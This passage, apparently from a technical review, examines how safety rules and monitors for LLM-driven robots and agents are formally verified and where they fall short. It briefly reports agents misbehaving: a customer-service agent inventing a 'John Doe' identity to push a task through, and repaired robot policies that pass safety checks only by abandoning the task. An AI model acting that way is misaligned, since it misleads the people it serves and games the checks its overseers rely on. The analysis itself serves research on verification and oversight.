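The verdict on the stove rule stays inconclusive however long the monitor runs. Bauer and colleagues discuss the same pattern with the rule that every request is eventually granted, and mention a proposal to call such properties non-monitorable. Because these rules are common in practice, Bauer and colleagues split "inconclusive" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the trace ended now. For the kitchen plan, the stove rule is possibly true at positions 0 and 1, possibly false at positions 2 and 3, while the stove is on, and possibly true afterwards.

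A shield has the same limit. Under the stove rule, the Safety Chip's automaton could always still reach an accepting state, so its monitor would never block a step. The monitor can only keep the agent from declaring itself finished while the stove is on, just as it kept the walking robot from stopping before it had visited the statue. It can't prevent a dead battery from stopping the robot while the stove is on.

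### Are RoboGuard's rules co-safe?

Ravichandran and colleagues argue that their check gives correct verdicts because the plan's formula and the safety formula are both "definitionally finite and thus co-safe". They cite Kupferman and Vardi's *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2010) for the term. In that paper, a formula is co-safe if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, which is a finite beginning after which every continuation satisfies the formula. It is a safety formula if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning after which no continuation satisfies the formula.

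G(!goto(person_1)) has no good prefix, because however long the robot has stayed away from the person, its next step could be goto(person_1). Every sequence that contains goto(person_1) is a bad prefix, so the formula is a safety formula but not co-safe. The same is true of the ban on inspecting the drill. The doorway rule has neither good nor bad prefixes, so it is neither safe nor co-safe. None of the three printed rules is therefore co-safe, though the formula for the proposed plan may be, since a finite plan is complete once the robot has carried out its actions.

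The check always ends because the plan's trace is finite. RoboGuard runs the plan through the automaton one action at a time and accepts it if the final state is an accepting one. This gives the right verdict on the plan for the ban on going to the person, but the ban is mislabelled as co-safe, which matters when interpreting a pass. If the rule were co-safe, a passing plan would contain a good prefix, and nothing the robot did later could break the rule. Passing a ban means only that the robot will not have broken it by the end of this plan, so the next plan needs its own check.

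### After the last step and between steps

A finite trace stops at its last position, so a verdict on it doesn't cover anything that happens afterward. The kitchen plan ends with the robot in the hall, holding a cup. If the robot then drops the cup, stands in someone's way for an hour or is told to light the stove, the verdict on the finished plan stays the same.

Alpern and Schneider treat a finite run as an infinite one by repeating its final state forever. This is harmless for a computer program that has halted, because its variables stop changing. For a robot in a kitchen, it means assuming that nobody touches the stove after the robot has finished.

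A pass also gives no information about delay. A plan satisfies the stove rule whether the flame burns for four seconds or four hours, as long as the stove is off at the end. The rule therefore misses real hazards, such as the burner left on too long in SafeAgentBench. Repeated use of X can limit the number of steps, but not how many seconds they take. For example, G(stove_on → X(¬stove_on ∨ X ¬stove_on)) requires the stove to be off again within two steps.

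Timed logics attach real durations to the trace. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart extend three-valued monitoring to a timed version of LTL. With a time limit, the doorway rule could become

G(at(doorway_1) → F≤10s ¬at(doorway_1))

which requires the robot to be out of the doorway within ten seconds of any moment it is there. The deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because once the robot has stood in the doorway for longer than ten seconds, no later action can repair the violation. A monitor can therefore report it. Checking the same rule before the robot moves would require an estimate of how long each action takes, which the preconditions and effects in an ordinary action model do not include.

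### Obeying every ban without doing the task

A plan that does nothing satisfies every ban that holds at the start, just as the kitchen robot that never left the hall satisfied the owner's rule. It also satisfies G(p → F q) if p is false at the start. A compliance rate therefore means little unless the task completion rate is reported with it.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports figures on both compliance and task completion. The agents it tested were customer-service programs, not robots, and they changed database records for simulated versions of an airline and an online shop in a benchmark called τ-bench. The benchmark counts a task as completed if the final database matches the correct one. A separate audit script looked for breaches of policy, such as changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity.

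Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared an unsupervised agent with one that had a verifier, which was the same language model with the company's policies in its prompt. The verifier could reject an action up to three times per turn, after which the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The table shows the share of tasks completed and the share completed without a breach.

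| Model and setting | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed without a breach | Verifier: completed | Verifier: completed without a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully. The 94.1% interception rate is for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. This rate probably covers a narrower set of breaches than the audit did, since nearly every task the model completed there with the verifier still contained a breach.

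There was almost no safe performance without the verifier, so the table does not support the idea that blocking destroyed it. Blocking also did not explain most of the failures, since episodes with no rejections or technical errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for episodes with rejections alone. The clearest drawback was the added computation, as the agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

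Many of the problems came from invented identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated system accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing the language-model verifier with a program that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain from an earlier lookup. They caution that much larger models may behave differently after a blocked action.

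In their review, Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding on enforcement, but they give it their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated the figures. Other results are more favourable to blocking. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short Python checks on the arguments of each tool call and the state of the database improved both safety and task success, because some of the blocked actions would have corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish.

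Dantas and colleagues also describe ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates the probability of a violation and warns in advance. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. None of the studies in their review compares ProbGuard with outright blocking on the same tasks.

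## Verified robot programs, and what happens when they are joined

When a language model writes a plan as a program, with branches that depend on sensors and loops that repeat until something changes, the plan can have infinitely many traces. The program checker of Yang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, a different team from the Safety Chip team, uses model checking to cover all of them. Their paper also contains a theorem, meant to save work on long tasks, that programs that each satisfy a safety property still satisfy it when the robot runs them one after another. The theorem is false as stated, but a narrower version is true and covers every rule in the paper.

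### From program text to automaton

The developer gives the language model two kinds of function to call. Sensing functions return true or false, and action functions make the robot act. Each function corresponds to a predicate. The main example is Jackal, an outdoor wheeled robot. It has one sensing function, pedestrian_observed(), and two action functions, velocity_publisher(), which commands a speed, and stop(). Their predicates are pedestrian, publish_velocity and stop. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, receives a task and descriptions of the functions, and writes a Python program. The checker then works in four stages.

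1. A standard parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which records which statements sit inside which loops and branches.
2. An algorithm walks through the tree and replaces each pattern with a small automaton. An "if" becomes a state without an action, with one arrow to the guarded action for when the condition is true and another that skips it. Consecutive calls become a chain. The algorithm cannot convert a program that uses a construct for which it has no rule.
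3. The environment model gets one state for every combination of sensor predicates, and an arrow from every state to every state, including itself.
4. The product pairs each point p in the program with each sensor reading q. It can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) if the program can go from p to p′ given the reading q, while q′ can be any reading at all. The label of (p, q) contains the action at p and the predicates that are true in q.

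A model checker then searches the product for a counterexample.

The third stage uses an environment model that allows every change the vocabulary can express. A pedestrian may appear or vanish at any step, so a proof does not depend on any assumption about how people move. Other systems restrict the environment model to prove more, but their proofs then depend on the restriction being true. The unrestricted model grows quickly, since n sensor predicates give 2ⁿ states and 4ⁿ transitions. With ten predicates, that is 1,024 states and about a million transitions.

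### Two programs for a right turn

The rule for the outdoor robot is G(pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity), which means that whenever "pedestrian" is true, the robot must not publish a velocity at the next step. The team asked GPT-4o-mini for a program that turns right at an intersection and got two different programs by changing the random seed.

The first program checks for a pedestrian and calls stop() if there is one. It then calls velocity_publisher() in either case. The table lists the program's possible traces but omits the sensor reading at the last step because it doesn't affect the verdict.

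| What the sensor returns | Trace | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian at the check | {}, {publish_velocity} | holds |
| Pedestrian at the check, none at the stop | {pedestrian}, {stop}, {publish_velocity} | holds |
| Pedestrian at the check and at the stop | {pedestrian}, {pedestrian, stop}, {publish_velocity} | fails |

The model checker returned the last case as a counterexample. Yang and colleagues describe it as another pedestrian arriving after the robot has stopped. It seems more likely that the first pedestrian is still crossing, but the predicate cannot distinguish the two situations. Unless stop() itself waits, the program commands the robot to drive on immediately.

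The second program is a loop that checks for a pedestrian on each pass, then stops if there is one and drives if there is not. Its automaton can enter the driving state only from the checking state, after a reading of "no pedestrian". The label just before any velocity command therefore never contains "pedestrian", however many times the loop runs. In the team's demonstration, the first program drove with a pedestrian in view and the second did not.

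### What the pass covers

The proof shows that when the detector has just returned true, the program's next step is not a velocity command. Yang and colleagues explain the rule in English as "the system should never publish velocity when seeing a pedestrian ahead", which is a stronger requirement. The trace {}, {pedestrian, publish_velocity} satisfies the formula, although a person has stepped out between the check and the command. The stronger rule would be G ¬(pedestrian ∧ publish_velocity), but no program that ever drives could satisfy it in this environment model, because a pedestrian can appear on any step. The X in the formula allows this gap between check and command without limiting how long it lasts. The gap is at most about a tenth of a second if the loop runs ten times a second, but two seconds if one velocity command starts a two-second turn.

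The rule also restricts only the commands a program sends, so the robot can keep moving even when the program passes. A loop that drives when the road is clear and otherwise does nothing would pass, even though it never calls stop(). A robot that keeps its last speed until a new command arrives would then continue towards the pedestrian. A robot that does stop still needs room to brake, and the rule doesn't account for its speed, because publish_velocity is true whether it is driving slowly or at full speed.

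The predicate pedestrian means that pedestrian_observed() returned true. If the detector misses a child behind a parked car, the predicate is false, so driving complies with the rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, a related paper by some of the same researchers, acknowledges that formal guarantees "are no longer valid" if the model leaves out information about the system, and suggests using tests to check whether the model is complete. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, criticise existing verification methods for typically assuming complete prior knowledge. The all-combinations model avoids part of this criticism because it assumes nothing about how the readings change, but it does assume that the readings are correct and that the list of sensor predicates includes everything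 relevant.

The team's second demonstration also involves a change between a check and an action. An indoor robot has to fetch a backpack from a lounge, and it may ask for help only while a person and the backpack are both in the room. The formula is G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask). The first program checks for the backpack once, then asks whoever is there once a second until someone agrees. In the counterexample, the robot asks when the backpack is gone. Someone might have taken it and answered "no", and the robot would then ask the next person. Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that ordinary testing would probably miss this case.

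The second program checks for both the person and the backpack on every pass, and the team reports that it satisfies the rule. Under the paper's own definitions it should fail, because any sensor reading can follow any other. The backpack can disappear between the check and the question, which gives a label that contains "ask" but not "backpack". The reported verdicts on all four programs are consistent if sensor readings stay fixed from a check until the action that depends on it. The checker may have worked that way, in which case its proofs assume that nothing changes in that interval.

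### Training the model on plans that passed

The checker's verdicts can also be used to select training data. The team asked the model for several programs per task, kept those that satisfied every rule, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs of task and program, with no labelling by hand. The training set had 100 pairs, all for random driving tasks such as going straight for 10 metres. On a separate set of driving tasks, the team then compared the original model with checkpoints saved after 130, 230 and 350 passes through the data.

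| Test | Design | Reported gain in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Driving tasks, same robot | Three rules, three checkpoints | Over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent |
| Two other robots | One task each, 20 programs per task, four rules | 30 percent on average |

A model given one worked example in its prompt, without any fine-tuning, did about as well on the driving tasks as the final checkpoint. In the second test, the indoor robot had to fetch the backpack, and Spot had to find a target and send a signal. The abstract gives only the 30 percent figure and omits that it comes from the test on unfamiliar robots. The paper also doesn't specify whether "percent" means percentage points or a relative increase.

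Twenty programs per task is a small sample. If compliance on one task rose from 10 programs out of 20 to 16, a 95% confidence interval for the true gain would run from roughly 2 to 58 percentage points. The average over four rules is somewhat steadier, but the four results are not independent because the rules were tested on the same programs.

All seven rules in the paper are bans, so an empty program satisfies them, and the training procedure does not test whether the selected programs complete the task.

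In *MAGS* (2026), language-model agents formalise safety requirements and repair programs until they pass. All 20 of the verified robot policies passed an independent test for collisions and for leaving the permitted area. But inspection showed that many of the repaired policies had become safe by avoiding any action whose effects were hard to prove safe, and so failed to do the manipulation task. *MAGS* adds simple success conditions to steer the agents away from such repairs, but keeps them outside the safety certificate because specifying success for arbitrary tasks is a separate problem.

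One of the three driving rules deserves a closer look:

G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop_sign) → X ¬stop)

The part before the arrow is true when there is a stop sign but no pedestrian or car, so the formula forbids the robot from stopping at a stop sign on an empty road. Without the inner ¬, it would mean that the robot should not stop unless there is a pedestrian, a car or a stop sign, which is presumably what the team meant. The error may be only in the printed version, but if the checker used the same formula, the fine-tuning favoured programs that drive past stop signs when nobody is around.

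### A theorem about joined plans

Driving a long route takes many manoeuvres, and checking one program for the whole route is expensive. Yang and colleagues propose verifying short programs once each, such as going straight, turning left or making a U-turn, and then running them in whatever order the route requires. Their Theorem 4.1 is meant to justify this. Let q be a state in which the first plan hands over, and q′ the initial state in which the second plan takes over. The theorem makes two assumptions:

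1. Each plan satisfies the safety property by itself.
2. For any prefix ψ̂ that is not bad, ψ̂ L₁(q) L₂(q′) is not bad either.

A bad prefix is a beginning that violates the property however it continues. L₁(q) is the first plan's label at the handover, and L₂(q′) is the second plan's first label. The theorem's conclusion is that the joined plan satisfies the property.

A kitchen rule refutes it. After touching raw meat, the robot must not touch salad until it has washed its hands:

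G(meat → (¬salad W wash))

In Plan A, the robot touches the meat and then opens a drawer. In Plan B, it opens the fridge and then touches the salad. Opening the drawer or the fridge changes none of the three predicates, so those steps have empty labels.

| Plan | Trace | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | {meat}, {} | satisfied, because A never touches salad |
| B | {}, {salad} | satisfied, because B never touches meat |
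| A, then B | {meat}, {}, {}, {salad} | broken at the last step |

The first assumption holds because each plan satisfies the rule. The second holds because the labels on either side of the junction are both empty. A prefix can turn bad only at a step where the robot touches salad, so adding two empty labels to an acceptable prefix leaves it acceptable. The conclusion is still false. Readers can check this counterexample by hand against the paper's definitions, though it does not come from the paper or from a published critique of it.

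The last step of the proof is wrong. It splits a trace of the joined plan into ψ₁ L₁(q) L₂(q′) ψ₂ and uses the claim that neither the part up to and including the junction nor the remainder ψ₂ contains a bad prefix to conclude that the whole trace contains none. This does not follow, because a violation can begin in the first plan and finish in the second. Here ψ₂ is {salad}, which is allowed as a trace on its own but forbidden after {meat}.

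The example also works without the neutral steps. The conversion algorithm gives every program an initial state with no action, so a program that only touches salad has the trace {}, {salad}. Running it after a program that only touches meat breaks the rule in the same way, and both assumptions still hold.

"Any prefix" in the second assumption could mean any acceptable sequence of labels or only a sequence that the first plan can produce. The kitchen plans meet the assumption on either reading, but the paper's driving plans meet it only on the second. On the first reading, ψ̂ can be {pedestrian}. A plan that hands over right after a velocity command then produces the bad prefix {pedestrian}, {publish_velocity}, even if the plan itself never drives after seeing a pedestrian.

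A revised version of the paper appeared in November 2025, with Neel Bhatt as an additional author. Its abstract makes the broader claim that "any arbitrary combination of the verified programs will also satisfy the safety specifications". Plans A and B are a counterexample. The revision also relies on the theorem for training. The model learns only to write safe components, which Yang and colleagues report takes half as long as fine-tuning on full programs.

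### Rules that look only one step ahead

The theorem does hold for rules whose violations can always be detected from a single label or two adjacent labels. Such a rule can be written as a list of forbidden pairs, since forbidding a label means forbidding every pair that contains it. Each adjacent pair in the joined trace lies inside the first plan, inside the second plan or at the junction. The first assumption rules out forbidden pairs inside either plan, and the second rules out one at the junction, so the joined trace satisfies the rule. The same argument extends to any number of plans, because each new plan adds only its own pairs and one more junction.

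All seven rules in the paper are of this kind. Six have the form "if this holds now, do not do that next", and the backpack rule concerns a single label. Each rule forbids an action in the last label it covers, and the algorithm's initial state never contains an action, so joining verified programs cannot break any of them. When the outdoor robot ran a sequence of verified manoeuvres, it obeyed the pedestrian rule throughout, as the narrower theorem predicts.

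The pedestrian rule still holds when verified plans are joined, because each plan must handle any sensor reading it might inherit from the plan before it. If the first right-turn program is split into one plan that stops if there is a pedestrian and another that simply drives, the checker accepts the first and rejects the second, because in the environment model a pedestrian may be present when the second plan starts. The checker therefore catches the fault before the plans are joined.

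The checker does not test a plan against the robot's possible past actions in the same way, so nothing in plan B's product represents a robot that has already touched meat. If the robot had a sensor for dirty hands, the developer could replace the kitchen rule with G(dirty → X ¬salad), which looks only one step ahead. The checker would then reject plan B unless the plan checked the robot's hands immediately before touching the salad.

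The theorem fails for even a slightly longer window. Suppose the robot must not touch salad within two steps of touching raw meat. If one plan ends by touching meat and the next takes a neutral step and then touches salad, the plans satisfy both assumptions, but the joined plan breaks the rule.

Joining two plans also requires the first to end. The loop in the second right-turn program has no exit in the lines the paper prints, so something else must end the turn before another manoeuvre can begin. The rule does not require the program to finish, so a program that turns forever also complies.

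### Carrying the rule's state across the junction

When a rule depends on what happened in earlier plans, the checker can track the relevant history through the state of the rule's automaton. For the kitchen rule, the automaton has three states, "clean", "contaminated" and "violated". Touching meat moves it from clean to contaminated, washing moves it back, and touching salad while contaminated moves it permanently to violated. An ordinary check of a plan starts the automaton in "clean". For the result to be usable in a longer sequence, the checker has to run each plan from every state except "violated" and record the possible end states for each.

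| Plan | Starting clean | Starting contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Touch meat, open drawer | contaminated | contaminated |
| Open fridge, touch salad | clean | violated |
| Wash hands | clean | clean |
| Wash hands, touch salad | clean | clean |

The table is enough to check any sequence of these plans. Plan A leads from clean to contaminated, and plan B leads from contaminated to violated, so A followed by B is unacceptable. Washing between them makes the sequence acceptable. A plan with branches may end in several states, and the checker then has to follow all of them. This method keeps much of the reduction in checking that Yang and colleagues wanted. With ten plans and two usable automaton states, 20 checks cover sequences of any length, whereas there are 1,000 sequences of three plans alone.

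A developer can avoid the table by requiring every plan to finish clean whenever it starts clean, with no violation along the way. Plans that meet this requirement can follow one another in any order. Plan A fails it unless the robot washes its hands at the end. The requirement also rules out harmless sequences in which the robot handles the meat in one plan and washes its hands in the next.

Contracts of this kind go back to Hoare logic, a method from the 1960s that describes each piece of a program by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. *Compositional Learning and Verification of NN Controllers* (2021) applies the idea to controllers built from neural networks. Its framework divides a program into components and sets a condition for each, so that the conditions together are enough to prove safety. It then proves each condition separately. Under Theorem 4.1,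 by contrast, the only condition linking the plans is on the two labels at the junction.

Developers who use language models to write robot plans may also want them to write the contracts. *Local Success Does Not Compose* tests this skill on ordinary software, using 400 synthetic programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program has two to five interdependent functions, and the model must write specifications for them that fit together. In 300 of the programs, the functions form a simple chain, like robot plans run one after another.

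## A farm mission planner whose language model also writes the formulas

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) presents a planner for farm robots in which one language-model agent writes the mission, a second writes a formula specifying what the mission must do, and a model checker tests the mission against the formula. The farmer types an instruction in English and needs no knowledge of logic. The value of passing the check therefore depends on whether the formula matches what the farmer meant.

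### From an instruction to a checked mission

The developer supplies a list of the robot's actions, the GPS outline of the farm and the layout of its trees. One example instruction is to go to the northernmost tree and take its temperature, then take a CO₂ reading if the temperature is below 30°C or a thermal picture if not. The system handles this instruction in six steps.

1. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 receive the instruction and the files separately. One writes the mission in XML, a structured text format, and the other writes a formula in linear temporal logic.
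2. The system compares how many tasks each agent found in the instruction. If the numbers differ, it assumes that the formula is wrong and asks for a new one.
3. Spot, a program for working with temporal logic, turns the formula into an automaton and generates sample traces that satisfy it.
4. An arbiter compares the samples with the instruction. The arbiter can be a person, but in the experiments it was GPT-5, which comes from a different company and so might not share Claude's biases. If the arbiter rejects the samples, the second agent rewrites the formula.
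5. A converter turns the mission into a model for SPIN, an established model checker, which checks it against the formula.
6. If SPIN finds a violation, the system assumes that the mission is wrong, because the arbiter has already approved the formula, and the first agent rewrites the mission. Otherwise the robot receives it.

The agents have ten retries per mission in total, including those for syntax errors. With shortened names, the formula for the example is

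goto_north ∧ X(read_temp ∧ X((temp < 30 ∧ X read_co2) ∨ (temp ≥ 30 ∧ X thermal_pic)))

The planner uses only co-safe formulas, which do not contain "always". A mission that follows the example and then seeds the whole orchard would therefore also satisfy the formula, although the comparison of task counts would probably catch the extra work.

### Results on 14 missions

Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried each of 14 missions five times. An attempt succeeded if the agents agreed, SPIN verified the mission and the result matched the user's intent, though they do not explain how they judged intent. A conflict is a rejection by the arbiter or SPIN after the task counts matched.

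| Type of mission | Missions | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording, such as "less than 30°C" | 5 | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit wording, such as "low" | 5 | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Requests from farmers | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers selected the farmers' requests from a collection of about 50, choosing ones that the robot could carry out. None of the farmers used "if" conditions. Each mission was also attempted only five times, and a mission that fails 30% of the time would still succeed in all five attempts about one time in six.

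Six of the seven failures were unresolved conflicts. In the seventh, either the agents never agreed on the number of tasks, or the mission passed the check and was still not what the user wanted. The published results do not show which happened, so they give no estimate of how often a verified mission is wrong.

The paper describes the system as, to its authors' knowledge, the first automated, formally verified mission planning pipeline. That claim is too broad, because Wu, Xiong and colleagues had already translated commands into temporal logic automatically and forced a robot's plan to satisfy the resulting formulas in *SELP*, accepted for ICRA 2025. The farm planner is more distinctive in writing the formula in parallel with the mission and then comparing the two.

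### When both agents misread the instruction

One test mission included the request to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". Zuzuárregui and Carpin point out that this has three possible meanings.

| Meaning | Steps | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at each tree | go to tree 1, read, go to tree 2, read | 4 |
| Two readings at each tree | go to tree 1, read, read, go to tree 2, read, read | 6 |
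| Two readings between the trees | go between the trees, read, read | 3 |

In their test, the formula had the wrong meaning, the arbiter rejected the sample traces, and the agent corrected the formula.

Suppose instead that the farmer wants two readings at each tree, but both agents choose one reading at each. The mission is goto(tree_1), read_co2, goto(tree_2), read_co2. The formula is

goto(tree_1) ∧ X(read_co2 ∧ X(goto(tree_2) ∧ X read_co2))

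The task counts match and SPIN finds no violation. The arbiter may well approve the sample trace, because it fits a natural reading of the sentence. The mission is then formally verified, but the robot takes two readings instead of four.

How often a wrong mission passes the comparison depends on how often the agents make the same mistake. Suppose an instruction has one plausible misreading and each agent adopts it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so about 1.2% of the missions that pass are wrong. If the agents always err together, the comparison detects none of the errors, and 10% of the missions that pass are wrong. Two copies of the same model are likely to share many errors. Zuzuárregui and Carpin keep the agents separate and compare only task counts because they found that sharing even trivial information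 introduced bias.

The retries can also spread a mistake between the formula and the mission. If the mission is right but the arbiter has approved a wrong formula with the same number of tasks, SPIN reports a violation and the system asks for a new version of the correct mission. Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose to blame one agent at a time because the agents otherwise tended to switch back and forth between answers.

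### How often translations are right

Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the bottleneck in verifying language-model agents. They cite results from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that asks models to translate English descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language for conventional planning programs. A translation is semantically correct if it describes the intended problem. Only 24.8% of translations were semantically correct for GPT-4o without worked examples, and only 34.2% for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task.

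GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL for 96.1% of the descriptions and a problem that a planner could solve for 94.4%, but the right problem for only 24.8%. So for about 70% of the descriptions, a planner could have produced a correct plan for the wrong problem. To judge correctness, Zuo and colleagues turned the starting state and goal into graphs, added every fact that the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched those of the reference answer.

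These figures are weak evidence about safety rules, because the benchmark covers only starting states and goals in three simple domains, such as block stacking. Many errors also came from a mismatch in convention, in which the models declared types for the objects although the version of the domain in their prompt had none. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mismatch.

Newer models still make many errors. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 48% of GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits, were wrong even when it was given twenty worked examples. For ordinary linear temporal logic, the error rates ranged from 50.3% to 64.9%. A much smaller model, T5, was wrong about 2% of the time after fine-tuning for this kind of translation.

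Part of that gap may again reflect conventions that a model can learn through fine-tuning but that are not in the instruction. The benchmark also contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get a perfect score.

### Voting and constrained decoding

SELP reduces translation errors by voting. A language model rewrites the command in 20 ways, and a fine-tuned model translates each version into a formula ten times. Spot groups the formulas that are logically equivalent, even if they look different, and the system uses a formula from the largest group. Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone navigation commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm sorting blocks.

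Wu and colleagues argue that if a model is right more than half the time, a majority vote over repeated samples can give high confidence. This works if the samples' errors are independent, but if most samples contain the same misreading, the vote will select it. In Wang and colleagues' tests with signal temporal logic, 37.5% of GPT-5.2's translations were wrong even when repeated samples agreed.

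SELP also uses the winning formula to restrict the planner through constrained decoding. The planning model proposes each step by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Like the Safety Chip, SELP tests each step against the formula's automaton. If a step violates the formula, SELP sets its probability to zero and samples again instead of explaining the violation to the model. The table shows the safety rate, Wu and colleagues' term for the share of plans that satisfied the command, on 500 test tasks in each domain.

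| Planner | Drone navigation | Block sorting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 69.6% |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% |

The commands set the order in which the robot visits rooms or moves blocks, so "safety" here means obeying the user. Constrained decoding guarantees only that a finished plan satisfies the translated formula. The translations were wrong for 2.0% of the drone commands and 4.8% of the block commands, which may explain many of SELP's remaining failures. Running out of time also counted as a failure.

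A formula printed in the paper shows how small such an error can be. Under one rule, a drone that has visited the green room may then visit the purple room or the blue room but not both. The printed formula begins "G green_room →". Because G applies only to green_room, the formula restricts only a drone that stays in the green room forever, and any other drone satisfies it automatically. The intended formula was presumably G(green_room → …). The mistake may be only in the figure, but the decoder would enforce either version equally strictly.

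### Bounding the error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses solved examples to decide how much confidence to require from a model. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to translation. The system builds a formula piece by piece, prompting GPT-4o ten times for each operator or predicate. The share of responses that give the same answer serves as the model's confidence in that answer. The system keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. If several remain, it prompts a second model, DeepSeek v3, with the same question and keeps only the answers that both models support. If there is still more than one, a person chooses.

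The threshold comes from 200 instructions with known formulas. Each instruction's score is 1 minus the lowest confidence that either model gave to any correct piece. For a 95% target, the system takes the 191st smallest of the 200 scores, q, and keeps answers with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If a new instruction comes from the same source as the 200, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The probability that its score is at most q, which keeps every correct piece among the options, is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%.

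The resulting theorem guarantees that the finished formula is correct with at least the target probability. It assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration data and that the person picks the correct option whenever it is available. The probability is an average over instructions, so the risk of error can be higher for a long or unusual instruction.

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery and transport tasks. They then tested it on similar tasks and on tasks involving communication, interaction with people, and exploration.

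| Target | Correct on similar tasks | Correct on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% |

The system asked a person for help with only 3.5% to 6% of the instructions for other tasks, so its requests for help gave little warning that its guarantee did not apply.

Whether a formula counts as "correct" also depends on how the people who wrote the reference formulas read the instruction. One instruction tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass to an office. It is unclear whether the delivery must come after the robot reaches the street. The researchers chose a formula that leaves the order open and counted the stricter one as an error. They acknowledge that the system could fall short of its target accuracy for a user who reads such instructions differently.

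Wang and colleagues use a related method to decide whether to accept or withhold a formula. Their score combines the agreement among five sampled translations with a test in which one model translates the formula back into English and another compares the result with the instruction. The method limits the share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong formula. With a 10% limit, the system accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's formulas in signal temporal logic. If wrong acceptances reach that limit, about 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong (10 divided by 34.7). For linear temporal logic, the system withheld every formula at this limit because GPT-5.2 made too many mistakes.

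### Review by a person

Someone who reads temporal logic can catch a mistake that all the models make. The Safety Chip relies on this kind of review, which takes an expert's time for every new formula. Dantas and colleagues doubt that writing rules by hand can scale to the range of places where agents work. They also report that asking users clarifying questions reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

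The farm planner lets the farmer take the arbiter's place and, instead of a formula, read sample traces such as "go to the northernmost tree, take its temperature, low, take a CO₂ reading". Traces are much easier to read, but the samples show only some of the behavior the formula allows. Suppose the instruction is to take a temperature and then a CO₂ reading, and the formula is F read_temp ∧ F read_co2, which allows either order. If every sample puts the temperature first, the farmer has no reason to reject the formula.

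### A rule nobody wrote

Even a perfect translation leaves out rules that the instruction does not mention. One farmer's mission included a 300-foot row of long beans. He had overestimated the size of his field, which measures about 285 by 275 feet, so a row that long parallel to either side would take the robot at least 15 feet past the boundary. The planner had the field's outline, but the results list all five attempts at the mission as successes.

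With shortened names, a formula for the mission could be

plant(beans) ∧ X(skip_row ∧ X plant(bittermelon))

The mission's trace is {plant(beans)}, {skip_row}, {plant(bittermelon)}, which satisfies the formula whether the first row is 30 or 300 feet long. The formula lacks a rule that the robot stays in the field until it has finished, written in_field U finished. The planner's co-safe formulas can express this rule, although they cannot express "always". The checker would also need to compute in_field from the robot's starting point and direction, the row length and the GPS outline, which a short program could do without a language model.

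More accurate translation would not have helped, because the farmer asked for a 300-foot row. Voting and conformal methods compare formulas with the instruction, so they cannot detect a rule that the instruction omits. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that the system also needs to verify constraints that could apply to every mission. A person could write and review a boundary rule once and apply it to all of a farm's missions.

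Proving that a system satisfies such rules is getting easier. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models well, because a small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Anthropic's models produced a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 2026. In October 2026, the company also announced machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries.

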